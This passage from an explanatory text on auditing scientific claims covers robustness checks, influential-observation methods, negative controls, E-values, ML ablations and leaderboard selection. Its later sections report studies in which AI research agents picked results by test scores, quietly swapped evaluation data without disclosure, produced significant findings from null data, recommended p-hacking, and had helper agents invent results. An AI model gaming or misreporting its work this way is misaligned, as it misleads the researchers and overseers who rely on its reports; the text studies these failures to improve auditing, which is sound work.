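Judging validity in advance prevents the auditor from rejecting options because of their results, but it doesn't make the judgement correct. In three of the ten papers, the agent rated the authors' main choice invalid, and the authors might well disagree. Human experts disagree too. Three reviewers with advanced statistical training looked for major errors in 40 of Miao and colleagues' AI analyses, and their agreement averaged only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor should therefore publish the results for each option separately, so that a reader who rejects one can still see the results of the others.

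Authors have the opposite incentive when they choose their own robustness checks, the alternative analyses that many papers report to support the main one. They can leave out any check that fails. They can also fill an appendix with near-copies of the main analysis, which is why Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant specifications. Even honest checks may cover little, because authors often change only one choice at a time. With four choices of two options each, the main analysis and four such checks cover only 5 of the 16 combinations. In five of Gao and Xiao's ten papers, the authors explicitly claimed that a result was robust, but the paper's own data did not support the claim. The choices most likely to overturn a conclusion were mostly ones the paper did not discuss. Referees can seldom discover these problems because they rarely see the data and code.

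Auditors can also report selectively. By the same calculation as before, the smallest of 20 independent estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors too low. A real effect of three standard errors would then look like one of 1.13, which is far from significant. An auditor who reported only that specification would make a sound result look like a failure. The Institute for Replication, which organised the study of 110 articles, warns its volunteers against searching for such specifications. It also sends each report to the original authors before publishing it. About two-thirds of the volunteers said this exchange had improved their report, often because the authors explained a variable or procedure that the volunteers had not understood.

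## Which parts of the evidence carry the conclusion?

An auditor can keep the analysis fixed and remove part of the evidence. If the conclusion no longer holds without a few observations, one dataset or one study, readers should know which ones, because an error or a chance result there would determine the conclusion.

The simplest check is leave-one-out analysis, in which the auditor re-runs the analysis once for each observation, leaving out only that observation. This would reveal the patient in the earlier example whose unusually fast recovery brought a drug trial's p-value below 0.05. It can miss influential groups, though, because when the auditor drops one of two similar outliers, the other can keep the estimate from changing much. Testing every group is rarely practical. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that 400 observations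 contain more than a billion groups of four, which would take over 33 years to check at one second each.

### The smallest group that reverses a result

Broderick and colleagues approximate the effect of dropping a group of observations without re-running the analysis for each group. Every observation starts with a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 removes it. The auditor calculates how fast the estimate changes when one observation's weight falls slightly, and assumes that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches 0. The predicted change is the observation's influence score. The auditor then adds up the scores, starting with the observations whose removal would most weaken the conclusion, until the total is large enough to reverse it. To check the prediction, the auditor re-runs the analysis once without those observations.

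In a regression on a single variable x, measured from its average, the score is −xr/Σx², where r is the vertical distance from the observation to the fitted line and the sum covers all observations. An observation therefore scores high only if its x is far from the average and the line fits it badly.

The best-known example is a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) with about 16,500 households in Mexico. The estimated effect on business profit was a loss of $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had a score of 4.95, so the predicted estimate without it was a gain of $0.40. Broderick and colleagues re-ran the regression without that household and got the same figure. Removing 15 households changed the estimate to a statistically significant gain of $7.03, and removing a different set of 14 changed it to a significant loss of $10.96.

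This is less damning than it sounds, because the original estimate was not significant and a small gain was already well within its margin of error. Removing the one household also cut the estimated variance by about 70%, which suggests that one extreme figure had made the whole trial imprecise. Besides, a non-significant result is always fragile in a large enough sample, because the change needed to make it significant shrinks as the sample grows, while the change from removing the most influential 1% of observations does not.

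Significant results can be fragile too. Oregon used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and winning improved seven measures of self-reported health. Most of the p-values were well below 0.01, yet for most measures Broderick and colleagues could reverse the sign of the effect by removing around 0.5% of about 22,000 people. For one measure, removing ten or eleven people made the effect non-significant. A result from a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor families was much less fragile. They had to remove 435 households, or 4% of the sample, before the effect on those families' consumption in the last period lost significance. For the families' better-off neighbours, removing three households was enough, although the original researchers had already excluded the neighbours who consumed most.

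A result can be fragile in this way even without outliers or a wrong model. Fragility depends mainly on how large the effect is compared with the noise in the data, and a larger sample does not remove it. If the influence scores follow a normal distribution, dropping the worst 1% of observations moves an estimate by about 2.7 standard errors in a sample of 10,000, and by about 27 in a sample of a million. An honestly obtained result from a million people with a p-value of one in a billion is about six standard errors from zero, so dropping the worst 1% would easily overturn it. Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution about applying fragile results to somewhat different populations, but they do not recommend discarding the results.

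It may be better to ask whether the group has more influence than chance would produce. Any dataset has a most influential group, so the auditor has to compare it with the most influential groups in ordinary samples. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) derives a test for this in linear regression and applies it to a finding that rugged terrain, which usually goes with lower incomes, goes with higher ones in Africa. The influence of the Seychelles on that finding was far beyond ordinary variation (p < 0.001). In a standard dataset on adult incomes, removing the most influential 1% of people cut the coefficient for being male from 0.062 to 0.021, but this influence was not excessive under the test. Reporting only the drop would have made a normal dataset look suspicious.

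### Where the approximation fails

A search for an influential group of data points can miss one that exists. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 points with a slope of about −1, then added a single point so far away that the fitted slope became +1. An outlier this extreme pulls the line almost onto itself, so the line fits it well and its influence score is close to zero. The approximation selected an ordinary point to drop instead. In another example, a clump of ten outliers changed the slope from −0.99 to +0.52. Adding up individual scores failed here too, even using the exact effect of dropping each point, because the outliers masked one another.

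A slower method passed all their tests. It drops the single most influential point, re-runs the analysis, and repeats this with the new results. But it never restores a point it has dropped. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points in which the most influential single point is not in the most influential group of three, so the method goes wrong at the first step.

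They also provide an exact solution for one coefficient in a linear regression. Dropping a group S lowers the coefficient by

(Σ xr over the dropped points) / (Σ x² over the points that remain).

The denominator of this fraction shrinks with every point dropped, so the effect of dropping a group is not the sum of the effects of dropping each point alone. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible change, takes the k points with the highest values of xr + ηx², calculates the change that dropping them causes, and uses that as the next guess. When the group stops changing, it is the most influential group of size k. For other kinds of analysis, failing to find a group that reverses the result does not prove that the result is robust. A reversal that the auditor confirms by re-running the analysis is conclusive, however the group was found.

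### Tests that should find nothing

A study can also be biased throughout, so that its conclusion survives whichever evidence the auditor removes. To check for this, the auditor can apply the same method to a question whose correct answer is "no effect". Suppose pupils volunteer for mathematics tutoring and later get better marks in the subject. Ambitious parents might explain both. The auditor repeats the analysis with marks in music, which the tutoring should not affect but ambitious parents might. If the tutored pupils also do better in music, the gain in mathematics may not come from the tutoring.

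Music marks serve here as a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* lists the conditions for a good one. The cause under study must not affect it, but the same unmeasured confounders (outside factors that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome) must. Researchers should also state in advance which way they expect the bias to go. Height would meet the first condition but not the second, because parents' ambition, a possible confounder here, does not affect how tall their children are.

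Economists and political scientists often call such checks placebo tests, which *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes as closely related to negative controls. In one version, the auditor pretends that the tutoring began a year earlier than it did and looks for a gain in marks before the real start. If one appears, the tutored pupils were already pulling ahead.

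Another version shuffles the labels. Suppose a team has data on 5,000 genes from 50 patients and 50 healthy people, picks the ten genes that best separate the groups, and reports how accurately a program can identify patients from those ten. The auditor assigns "patient" and "healthy" at random and repeats everything, including the choice of genes. Accuracy should fall to about 50%, but it will stay well above that if the team chose the genes using the same people it later tested the program on. Shuffling only after choosing the genes would hide this problem.

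A failed control does not identify the source of the bias. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* points out that measurement error or missing data can also produce an association where none should exist, and that two opposite biases can cancel out and make a biased study look unbiased. Auditors can also find a failure just by running enough controls, so they should choose the controls beforehand and report all of them.

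### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

If there is no suitable control, the auditor can calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce the whole result. Suppose night-shift workers get a disease twice as often as other people, a risk ratio (RR) of 2. Smoking could explain this if night workers smoke more and smoking causes the disease. A confounder whose risk ratio is a with the exposure and b with the outcome can multiply the observed risk ratio by at most ab/(a + b − 1). Setting a and b equal and solving for the value that accounts for the whole effect gives the E-value:

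E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, this is 2 + √2, or 3.41. To explain away the association, a confounder equally related to night work and the disease would need a risk ratio of at least 3.41 with each, beyond what the measured variables already explain. If its ratio with one were only 2.5, its ratio with the other would have to be at least 6. The method generalises an earlier one by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, according to *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science*.

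*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains how to adapt the formula. One first inverts a risk ratio below 1, so 0.5 also gives 3.41. Odds ratios can go straight into the formula if fewer than about 15% of people have the outcome; otherwise, one first takes their square root. An odds ratio of 4 for a common outcome therefore gives 3.41, whereas skipping the square root would give 7.46.

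The main criticism of the E-value is that it contains almost no new information, because it is only the risk ratio in another form. Two studies with a risk ratio of 2 both get an E-value of 3.41, even if one measured every plausible confounder and the other measured none. The E-value also can't show whether a confounder strong enough to explain away the association exists. Selection is a further problem for an audit. If researchers report the largest of twenty risk ratios, the E-value will be larger too, and the claim will look safer.

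In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur try to prevent such misuse. They ask researchers to name specific confounders they could not measure, and to compare the E-value with associations for variables they did measure or associations reported in earlier studies. They also ask for an E-value for the confidence interval. If the interval around the risk ratio of 2 runs from 1.2 to 3.3, its lower end has an E-value of only 1.69, so a much weaker confounder could make the data compatible with no effect.

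### Datasets, baselines and seeds

Machine learning researchers usually support a new method by comparing its scores with those of older methods, called baselines, on several datasets. An auditor can leave out each dataset in turn and recompute the average gain. Suppose a method beats the best baseline by 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and 4.5 points on five datasets. The average gain is 1 point, but without the fifth dataset it is about 0.1. The method may be very useful for data like the fifth set, but the results don't support a claim of general improvement.

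Rankings of AI models can depend on even less. Two versions of GPT-4 once held the top places on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, swapped them. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a small open model. The two versions must have been nearly tied, so the swap does not show that the whole ranking is unreliable.

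The datasets that researchers leave out are the more serious problem. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared 13 forecasting methods, from simple classical formulas to neural networks, on varied benchmark datasets. For each method, they looked for the selection of datasets on which it would rank highest.

| Datasets reported | Methods that can look best | Methods that can reach the top three |
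|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

By choosing which four datasets to report, a typical number in this field, a researcher could make any of six of the 13 methods come first. One of the neural networks, Informer, could come first on as many as five well-chosen datasets, although its rank across the whole collection ranged from 1st to 13th. Roque and colleagues found that the risk of wrongly identifying a method as the best was about 40% lower with six datasets than with three. Their percentages show what a researcher could achieve by selecting datasets, not how many researchers do this. Their definition of cherry-picking even includes a random choice of a few unrepresentative datasets.

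*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes the same point with a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every time series and compares the rest in the standard way. It beat the standard method on all twenty chosen datasets but did badly on the full archive. The paper also quotes researchers who used 48 of the archive's 85 datasets, and acknowledges that an outsider cannot tell whether they chose those 48 before or after seeing the results. If their code is public, an auditor can run their method on the other 37.

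If a paper compares methods by their average rank across datasets, removing a baseline can change the order of the remaining methods. Suppose method A comes first, B second and C third on three datasets, while on two others B comes first, C second and A third. B has the better average rank, 1.6 against 1.8 for A. Without C, A has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6 for B, although no score has changed. Adding a baseline is usually more informative than removing one. Roque and colleagues cite a study in which a simple one-layer linear model beat elaborate neural networks on several forecasting datasets, so papers that compared those networks only with one another had left out a stronger competitor.

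A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. The auditor should ask for the score from every seed and check whether the gain remains when the best seed is excluded. By the earlier calculation for the largest of several estimates, the best of five runs scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation between seeds is half a point, a team that compares the best of its five runs with a single run of the baseline will report an average gain of nearly 0.6 points even if its method has no effect.

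### What an ablation has to hold fixed

Machine-learning papers often include an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system to see what depends on it. Suppose a model scores 84 with a new module and 81 without it. The conclusion that the module adds three points is a causal claim, and it holds only if nothing else that affects the score changed along with the module.

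Tuning often differs between the full and reduced models. Researchers usually try many settings, such as different learning rates. If they try 100 settings for the full model and five for the reduced one, the full model has an advantage even if the module does nothing. If scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of one point and a roughly normal distribution, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 points above the mean and the best of five is 1.2 above, so 1.3 of the three points could come from tuning alone. Reusing the full model's settings for the reduced model is no fairer, because the team chose them to suit the full model. Each version needs its own search, with the same number of trials and range of settings. The team should choose the best settings on separate validation data and use the test data only once.

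A model with an extra module is larger and takes more calculation per training step, and a larger model often scores higher whatever its extra parts do. A fairer comparison replaces the module with an ordinary one of the same size and trains both versions on the same data, with the same set of seeds and the same total compute (the amount of calculation used in training). If the module still adds three points, the authors can attribute the gain to its design and not merely its size.

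There is evidence that these precautions matter. Roque and colleagues cite a 2020 re-examination of metric learning (training networks to judge how similar two items are), which found that gains were inflated because researchers compared networks of different designs and used test results while developing their methods.

Even a fair ablation can mislead if two components do the same job. A model might score 84 without module A, 84 without module B, and 79 without both. Removing one at a time would suggest that neither matters, just as a leave-one-out analysis can miss two outliers that mask each other. The auditor should ask for some joint removals, at least of components with similar functions.

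### Does a fragile result mean a selected one?

An auditor who finds that a conclusion depends on one odd exclusion or one dataset will suspect that the researchers chose it for the result. Bayes' rule shows how far the fragility supports this suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers selected 30% of the claims in a field for their results, and that 80% of the selected claims and 30% of the others are fragile. Among 1,000 claims, 240 are selected and fragile, and 210 are fragile but not selected. The probability that a fragile claim is selected is

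240 / (240 + 210) = 53%.

The fragility raises the probability of selection from 30% to 53%. The second figure depends on how common selection was to begin with, which the auditor seldom knows.

| Selected claims in the field | If the claim is fragile | If the claim is robust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 3% |
| 30% | 53% | 11% |
| 50% | 73% | 22% |

The choice of fragility test also matters, because honest results can fail some tests almost as often as selected ones. In a very large sample, dropping the 1% of observations that most support a claim can overturn most honest results. If 95% of selected claims and 90% of the others failed such a test, a failure would raise the probability of selection only from 30% to 31%.

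More specific evidence can make the case much stronger. For example, a paper may not explain a fragile choice, although researchers with a good reason for an unusual exclusion will often mention it. Suppose the explanation is missing for 60% of the fragile claims that are selected and 30% of those that aren't. That leaves 144 selected claims and 63 others, so the probability that a claim was selected rises to 70%.

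The probability that a claim was selected rises again if the choice differs from the team's earlier practice. Suppose a team has always excluded reaction times above three seconds, but in this paper excludes those above two, and the result depends on the change. The earlier papers are the best available guide to what the team would have done if the data had come out differently. If half of the 144 selected claims and a fifth of the 63 others involve such a departure, 72 selected claims and about 13 others remain, so the probability is 85%. A dated record that the team adopted the new limit before it had the data would remove the suspicion about that choice.

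The strongest sign of selection is that every unreported variant contradicts the reported result. If 19 of 20 equally defensible analyses show a loss and the paper reports the one that shows a gain, a researcher looking for a gain was 20 times as likely to report that analysis as one choosing at random. Starting again from 30%, the probability of selection is about 90%. The auditor should not also count the result's fragility as evidence, since it consists of the same 19 contrary analyses. The calculation fails if the reported analysis is the standard one in the field.

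A robust result can also be selected, as 11% of the robust claims in the first example were. Suppose a forecasting team tries its method on thirteen datasets and reports only the four on which it wins by a wide margin. The auditor can drop any of the four, remove the best seed and change the settings, and the method will still come first. Similarly, if a team runs ten experiments and publishes only the most successful one, the result may hold under every specification and whichever participant the auditor drops, because all those checks use the same lucky sample. Removing evidence tests only what the researchers reported. An auditor needs a record of everything they ran to find out whether they left out nine datasets or nine experiments.

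## How much more can an auditor find with the full record of experiments?

The log of a computational experiment lists the commands someone ran, when they ran them and what came out. With the log and the code, an auditor can count the variants a team tried, put them in order and see which ones the paper omits. If the log contains twenty tests and the paper reports one, the auditor knows to correct for twenty. A hypothesis that first appears in the files an hour after the result it explains is post hoc, even if it sounds natural in the introduction. If a forecasting team reports four datasets out of thirteen, the auditor can find the other nine results in the log.

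Few human researchers keep such a complete record, because they overwrite files and forget what they tried. AI research systems can automatically save every plan, command and result, which is why much of the evidence on what a full record adds comes from studies of AI-run research.

### Choosing a result by its test score

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper. Both run several candidate experiments and use a language model to pick the one to develop or report. That choice should depend only on training and validation results. Test data are meant to estimate performance on unseen data, and picking the candidate with the best test score inflates that estimate because the best score is partly luck. Among five equally good candidates,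 the best test score is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, as calculated earlier for the best of five runs.

The systems sorted strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, an invented task that could not have been in their training data. From the logs of 20 projects for each system, Luo and colleagues took five candidates per project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They had the system choose among the five, ten times per project. Then they reversed the order of the test scores only, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They had the system choose again.

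| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

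This is a clean counterfactual test because only the test scores changed, so any shift in the system's choices beyond chance must come from them. The original condition could not have shown this. The best candidate led on every score, so a system that used only test scores would have made the same choices as one that never used them. Here the same program ran on both versions of the data, whereas an auditor of a human team has to guess what the researchers would have reported if the data had come out differently.

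The shift does not seem to come from a careful researcher's caution about candidates that look like programming errors because they combine excellent validation results with a terrible test score. Reversing five scores leaves the middle one where it was, so a system wary of such mismatches should have moved to the third candidate. Agent Laboratory hardly did, and The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate less often than before. The published significance levels are probably too extreme because the 200 choices in each condition come from only 20 projects, but the shift is far too large for that to matter.

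### Choices missing from the finished papers

Luo and colleagues also gave each system a list of 20 datasets and asked it to pick four for its evaluation. The datasets ranged from very easy to very hard, but their names were random letters and their order changed in every run. The only clue to a dataset's difficulty was its best previous score, which Luo and colleagues had made up. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it had these scores, compared with 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. Random selection would produce that set about once in 4,845 runs.

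Neither habit is post hoc, because the systems chose their datasets before running any experiments. A reader of one paper could still think an easy set of datasets was picked after the results, and could correct that mistake by checking the log. But the log would not reveal Agent Laboratory's habit of using the first four datasets listed, because that choice looks harmless in any single run. Finding the habit took about a thousand runs with shuffled lists.

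In another experiment, Luo and colleagues looked for systems that trained on the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a method that learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded this limit in five of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of them. The code showed that it had evaluated its methods on part of the dataset or on a new dataset it had created, rather than training on the test data. The papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. One of these papers reported 66%, below the limit of 70%, so even a reader who knew the limit would have needed the code or the log to find the substitution.

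### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues measured how much the extra material helps by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit projects from both systems for four faults: badly chosen benchmarks, leaked test data, misleading metrics and post hoc selection. They used 200 projects for each fault, half of which had it. The model received instructions on what to look for and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

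| What the auditor received | Accuracy | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four faults, paper alone | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| All four faults, with logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |
| Post hoc selection, paper alone | 53.5% | 32% | 25% |
| Post hoc selection, with logs and code | 70% | 67% | 27% |

Given only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. Human readers have trouble too. Miao and colleagues had AI agents with opposing beliefs search the same data, and 78% of the resulting reports won approval from most of the human experts who reviewed them.

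Giving the model the logs and code doubled the share of post hoc selection it caught, but it still flagged more than a quarter of the sound projects. Suppose that 30% of papers involve post hoc selection. A flag based on the paper alone would raise that probability to 35%, and a flag based on the full record would raise it to 52%. Nearly half of the papers flagged from the full record would therefore be sound, so a flag is a reason to check the log at the place the model identifies.

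Luo and colleagues planted leaked test data and misleading metrics by hand because these faults were rare or absent in the real projects. They describe planting leaks by changing the code and the logs but not the paper, so the paper may have contained no sign of them. This would exaggerate the advantage of having the logs. The gain for post hoc selection is probably more realistic, since both systems selected results post hoc without being prompted to.

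Newer models may be better auditors. *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) reports a check of its own log auditors, which used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three flagged all five runs in which an agent was known to have gamed its evaluation, and human reviewers agreed with the verdict in 15 further audit reports. These samples are small, and even with no errors in 15 independent reports, the true error rate could be as high as 18%. Gaming an evaluation may also be easier to recognise than quietly keeping the best of several runs.

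### AI-run research in 2026

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which are 2025 systems, on models that are now old. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. One wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices".

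Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw output and all the code they had saved, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more attractive claims but dropped them when the tests failed. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking.

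The reviewer's criticism may be consistent with the log. The agent changed its main claim as results came in and picked its examples by hand, so the final paper was partly post hoc. But the logs showed no sign that it had left out unfavourable results to strengthen its story. An auditor with only the paper could not have distinguished post hoc analysis from selective reporting. However, this evidence comes from two research questions, and the agents knew that someone would grade their work.

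Agents behave worse when a user wants a particular answer. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company whose staff use an agent to analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. One user asked it to look for valid reasons to remove a date. A final report would include only the exclusion and the reason for it, but the session record shows that the user wanted to exclude the date before having a reason. The company now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, and for data excluded or experiments extended after someone has seen the results.

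In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, instead of the 5% expected by chance.

They also found a way to use a record that no human project has, which is the agent itself. Gelman and Loken's question about forking paths was whether researchers would have run the same analysis on different data. An auditor can put that question to an agent by resetting it and running it again on many random subsamples of the data. If it picks the reported analysis more often when that analysis happens to look good, the results are driving the choice. Let λ be the probability that the agent picks the analysis when its p-value is at least as small as the reported p, divided by the probability that it picks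 it at all. By Bayes' rule, if there is no effect,

P(p-value ≤ p, given that the agent picked the analysis) = λ × p.

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. When replayed on subsamples, it picks the same analysis 30% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the p-value is 0.03 or lower. The ratio of these rates, λ, is 2, so the corrected p-value is 0.06 and the result is no longer significant. If the agent always picks the same analysis, λ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%.

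Replaying an agent is more reliable than asking it what it did. Given survey data on immigration and support for welfare, an agent running on GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search. When replayed, it still picked the same analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis was significant. Other agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had considered, but this didn't solve the problem because the list of analyses also depended on the data.

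The method requires the auditor to run the agent many times with the same model and tools. It also assumes that the agent's way of choosing is stable and that the user fixed the instructions before seeing any results. If a person read the first answer and asked for a better one, rerunning the agent would not capture that person's part in the selection.

### Private versions on a public leaderboard

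Companies also try many variants of their own models and publish the score of one. Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the site's comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. The scores of versions a company did not release stayed unpublished. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor that had complained to the site about how rarely its model appeared.

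How much a company gains by testing many versions and keeping the best is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but they report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. They also submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlap, as one would expect from chance. The company, which runs the site, estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation mixes gains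 from luck, which are a bias, with gains from choosing versions that really are better, and that helping companies find those versions is part of a benchmark's purpose.

The technical objection is sound, and the 100-point figure should not be treated as a measure of bias. But the bias from luck alone can still exceed 11 points while votes are few. The intervals around the two copies' scores extended about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high until new votes corrected it. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

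This would not give outsiders the missing scores. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the site's first replies did not address this point, and that unpublished scores hide how well companies are doing at building useful models. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

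Without a full record of experiments, an auditor can calculate how many hidden versions a developer would need to have tried for a published lead to lose its statistical support. This is similar to an E-value, which gives the strength a hidden confounder would need to explain away an association. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate this number for different assumptions about how closely the versions' scores move together. Trying near-identical versions adds little chance of a lucky high score, so in their examples 27 versions call for the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions. One model's lead over the next lost its statistical support if the developer had tried three or more versions. But 391 of the 394 leads over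 the next-ranked model lacked support even assuming no hidden versions, so a full record could not have shown those leads to be supported.

### Models and prompts nobody mentions

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by political ideology, and then test whether the labels differ between groups. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt are researcher degrees of freedom, though they affect the data and not the analysis. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. They tested 2,361 hypotheses on the 13 million labels this produced and compared each conclusion with the one reached using human labels.

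Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and with small models about half were. These are error rates for researchers who pick a reasonable model and prompt without looking for a particular result. A researcher who was free to choose among the models and a handful of reworded prompts could do much more:

- produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no effect
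- hide 98.1% of the effects that the human labels did show
- reverse the direction of 68.3% of them.

The human labels are an imperfect standard. A hypothesis counted as having no effect if its p-value with human labels was above 0.05, so changing a few labels could move a p-value from 0.06 to below 0.05 and produce an apparent false positive. The error rate approached 70% near the threshold, and part of that must come from comparing two uncertain results. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

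A paper that names one model and one prompt looks the same whether the researchers tried only that pair or fifty others as well. Baumann and colleagues consider deliberate manipulation virtually undetectable afterwards. Rerunning the published prompt would not reveal the other attempts, but a complete log of requests to the models would. Without a log, the auditor can have people label a sample of the texts and repeat the test with those labels. The false positive rate was around 10% with 100 human labels, but a sample that small will miss many real effects.

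### Where the record falls short

A complete log of one run doesn't show whether that run was selected from several. Someone could run an AI research system twenty times and submit only the most impressive paper, with a complete log of the run that produced it. Kirgis and colleagues raise a similar concern that companies sending AI-written papers to conferences can report the acceptances but not the failures. To check for unreported runs, an auditor needs records for the whole account, such as the model provider's bills or the list of jobs on a computing cluster. Even these records won't include work done on another account or a private machine.

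Logs are also easy to edit. Luo and colleagues planted faults in the code and altered the logs to match. Their auditing model caught 83% of the projects with leaked test data, but the altered logs in those projects described the leak. Someone hiding a leak would alter the logs to describe a clean run. Researchers can guard against the suspicion that they edited their logs later by sending each day's log, or its hash, to an outside party during the project.

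Six days of an agent's work can produce more text than anyone will read closely. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that reading logs involves discretion and that they may have been more likely to notice the failures they expected. Language models can read more, but how well they audit a record depends on how it is organised. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that saves checkpoints and records where each result came from. In a comparison by the system's developers, auditing agents were more accurate with its records than with another system's notebooks and transcripts, or with an ordinary folder of code, outputs and chronological logs.

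An agent's log usually contains both commands and explanations, and the explanations are less trustworthy. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites research showing that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, even when the model has no incentive to deceive. If an agent writes that it dropped a dataset because of missing values, the auditor can count the missing values and check whether the agent had seen the result before dropping the dataset.

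## What does a claim about a circuit assert, and how is minimality defined?

A researcher who says that a circuit explains a behaviour usually makes three claims: the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, it includes everything the model uses for the task, and it contains nothing unnecessary. Each claim has its own test, but researchers define these tests differently, so two papers can both call a circuit minimal and mean different things. An auditor should work out which definition a paper uses before rerunning any experiments.

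### How to switch off part of a model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total that all later components read. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs. An edge joins two nodes if one reads the other's output. A circuit is a part of this graph that connects the input to the output.

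The natural next word after "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The logit difference here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If the difference is zero, the two names are equally probable. If it is 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", because e^3.56 is about 35.

To see what a circuit does alone, researchers ablate everything outside it. Later components still need an input from an ablated head, so the researchers have to put something in place of its output:

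- In zero ablation, they replace the output with zeros.
- In mean ablation, they use the head's average output over a reference set of sentences.
- In resample ablation, they use its output on a corrupted sentence, such as "When Alice and Tom went for a walk, Kate gave an apple to".

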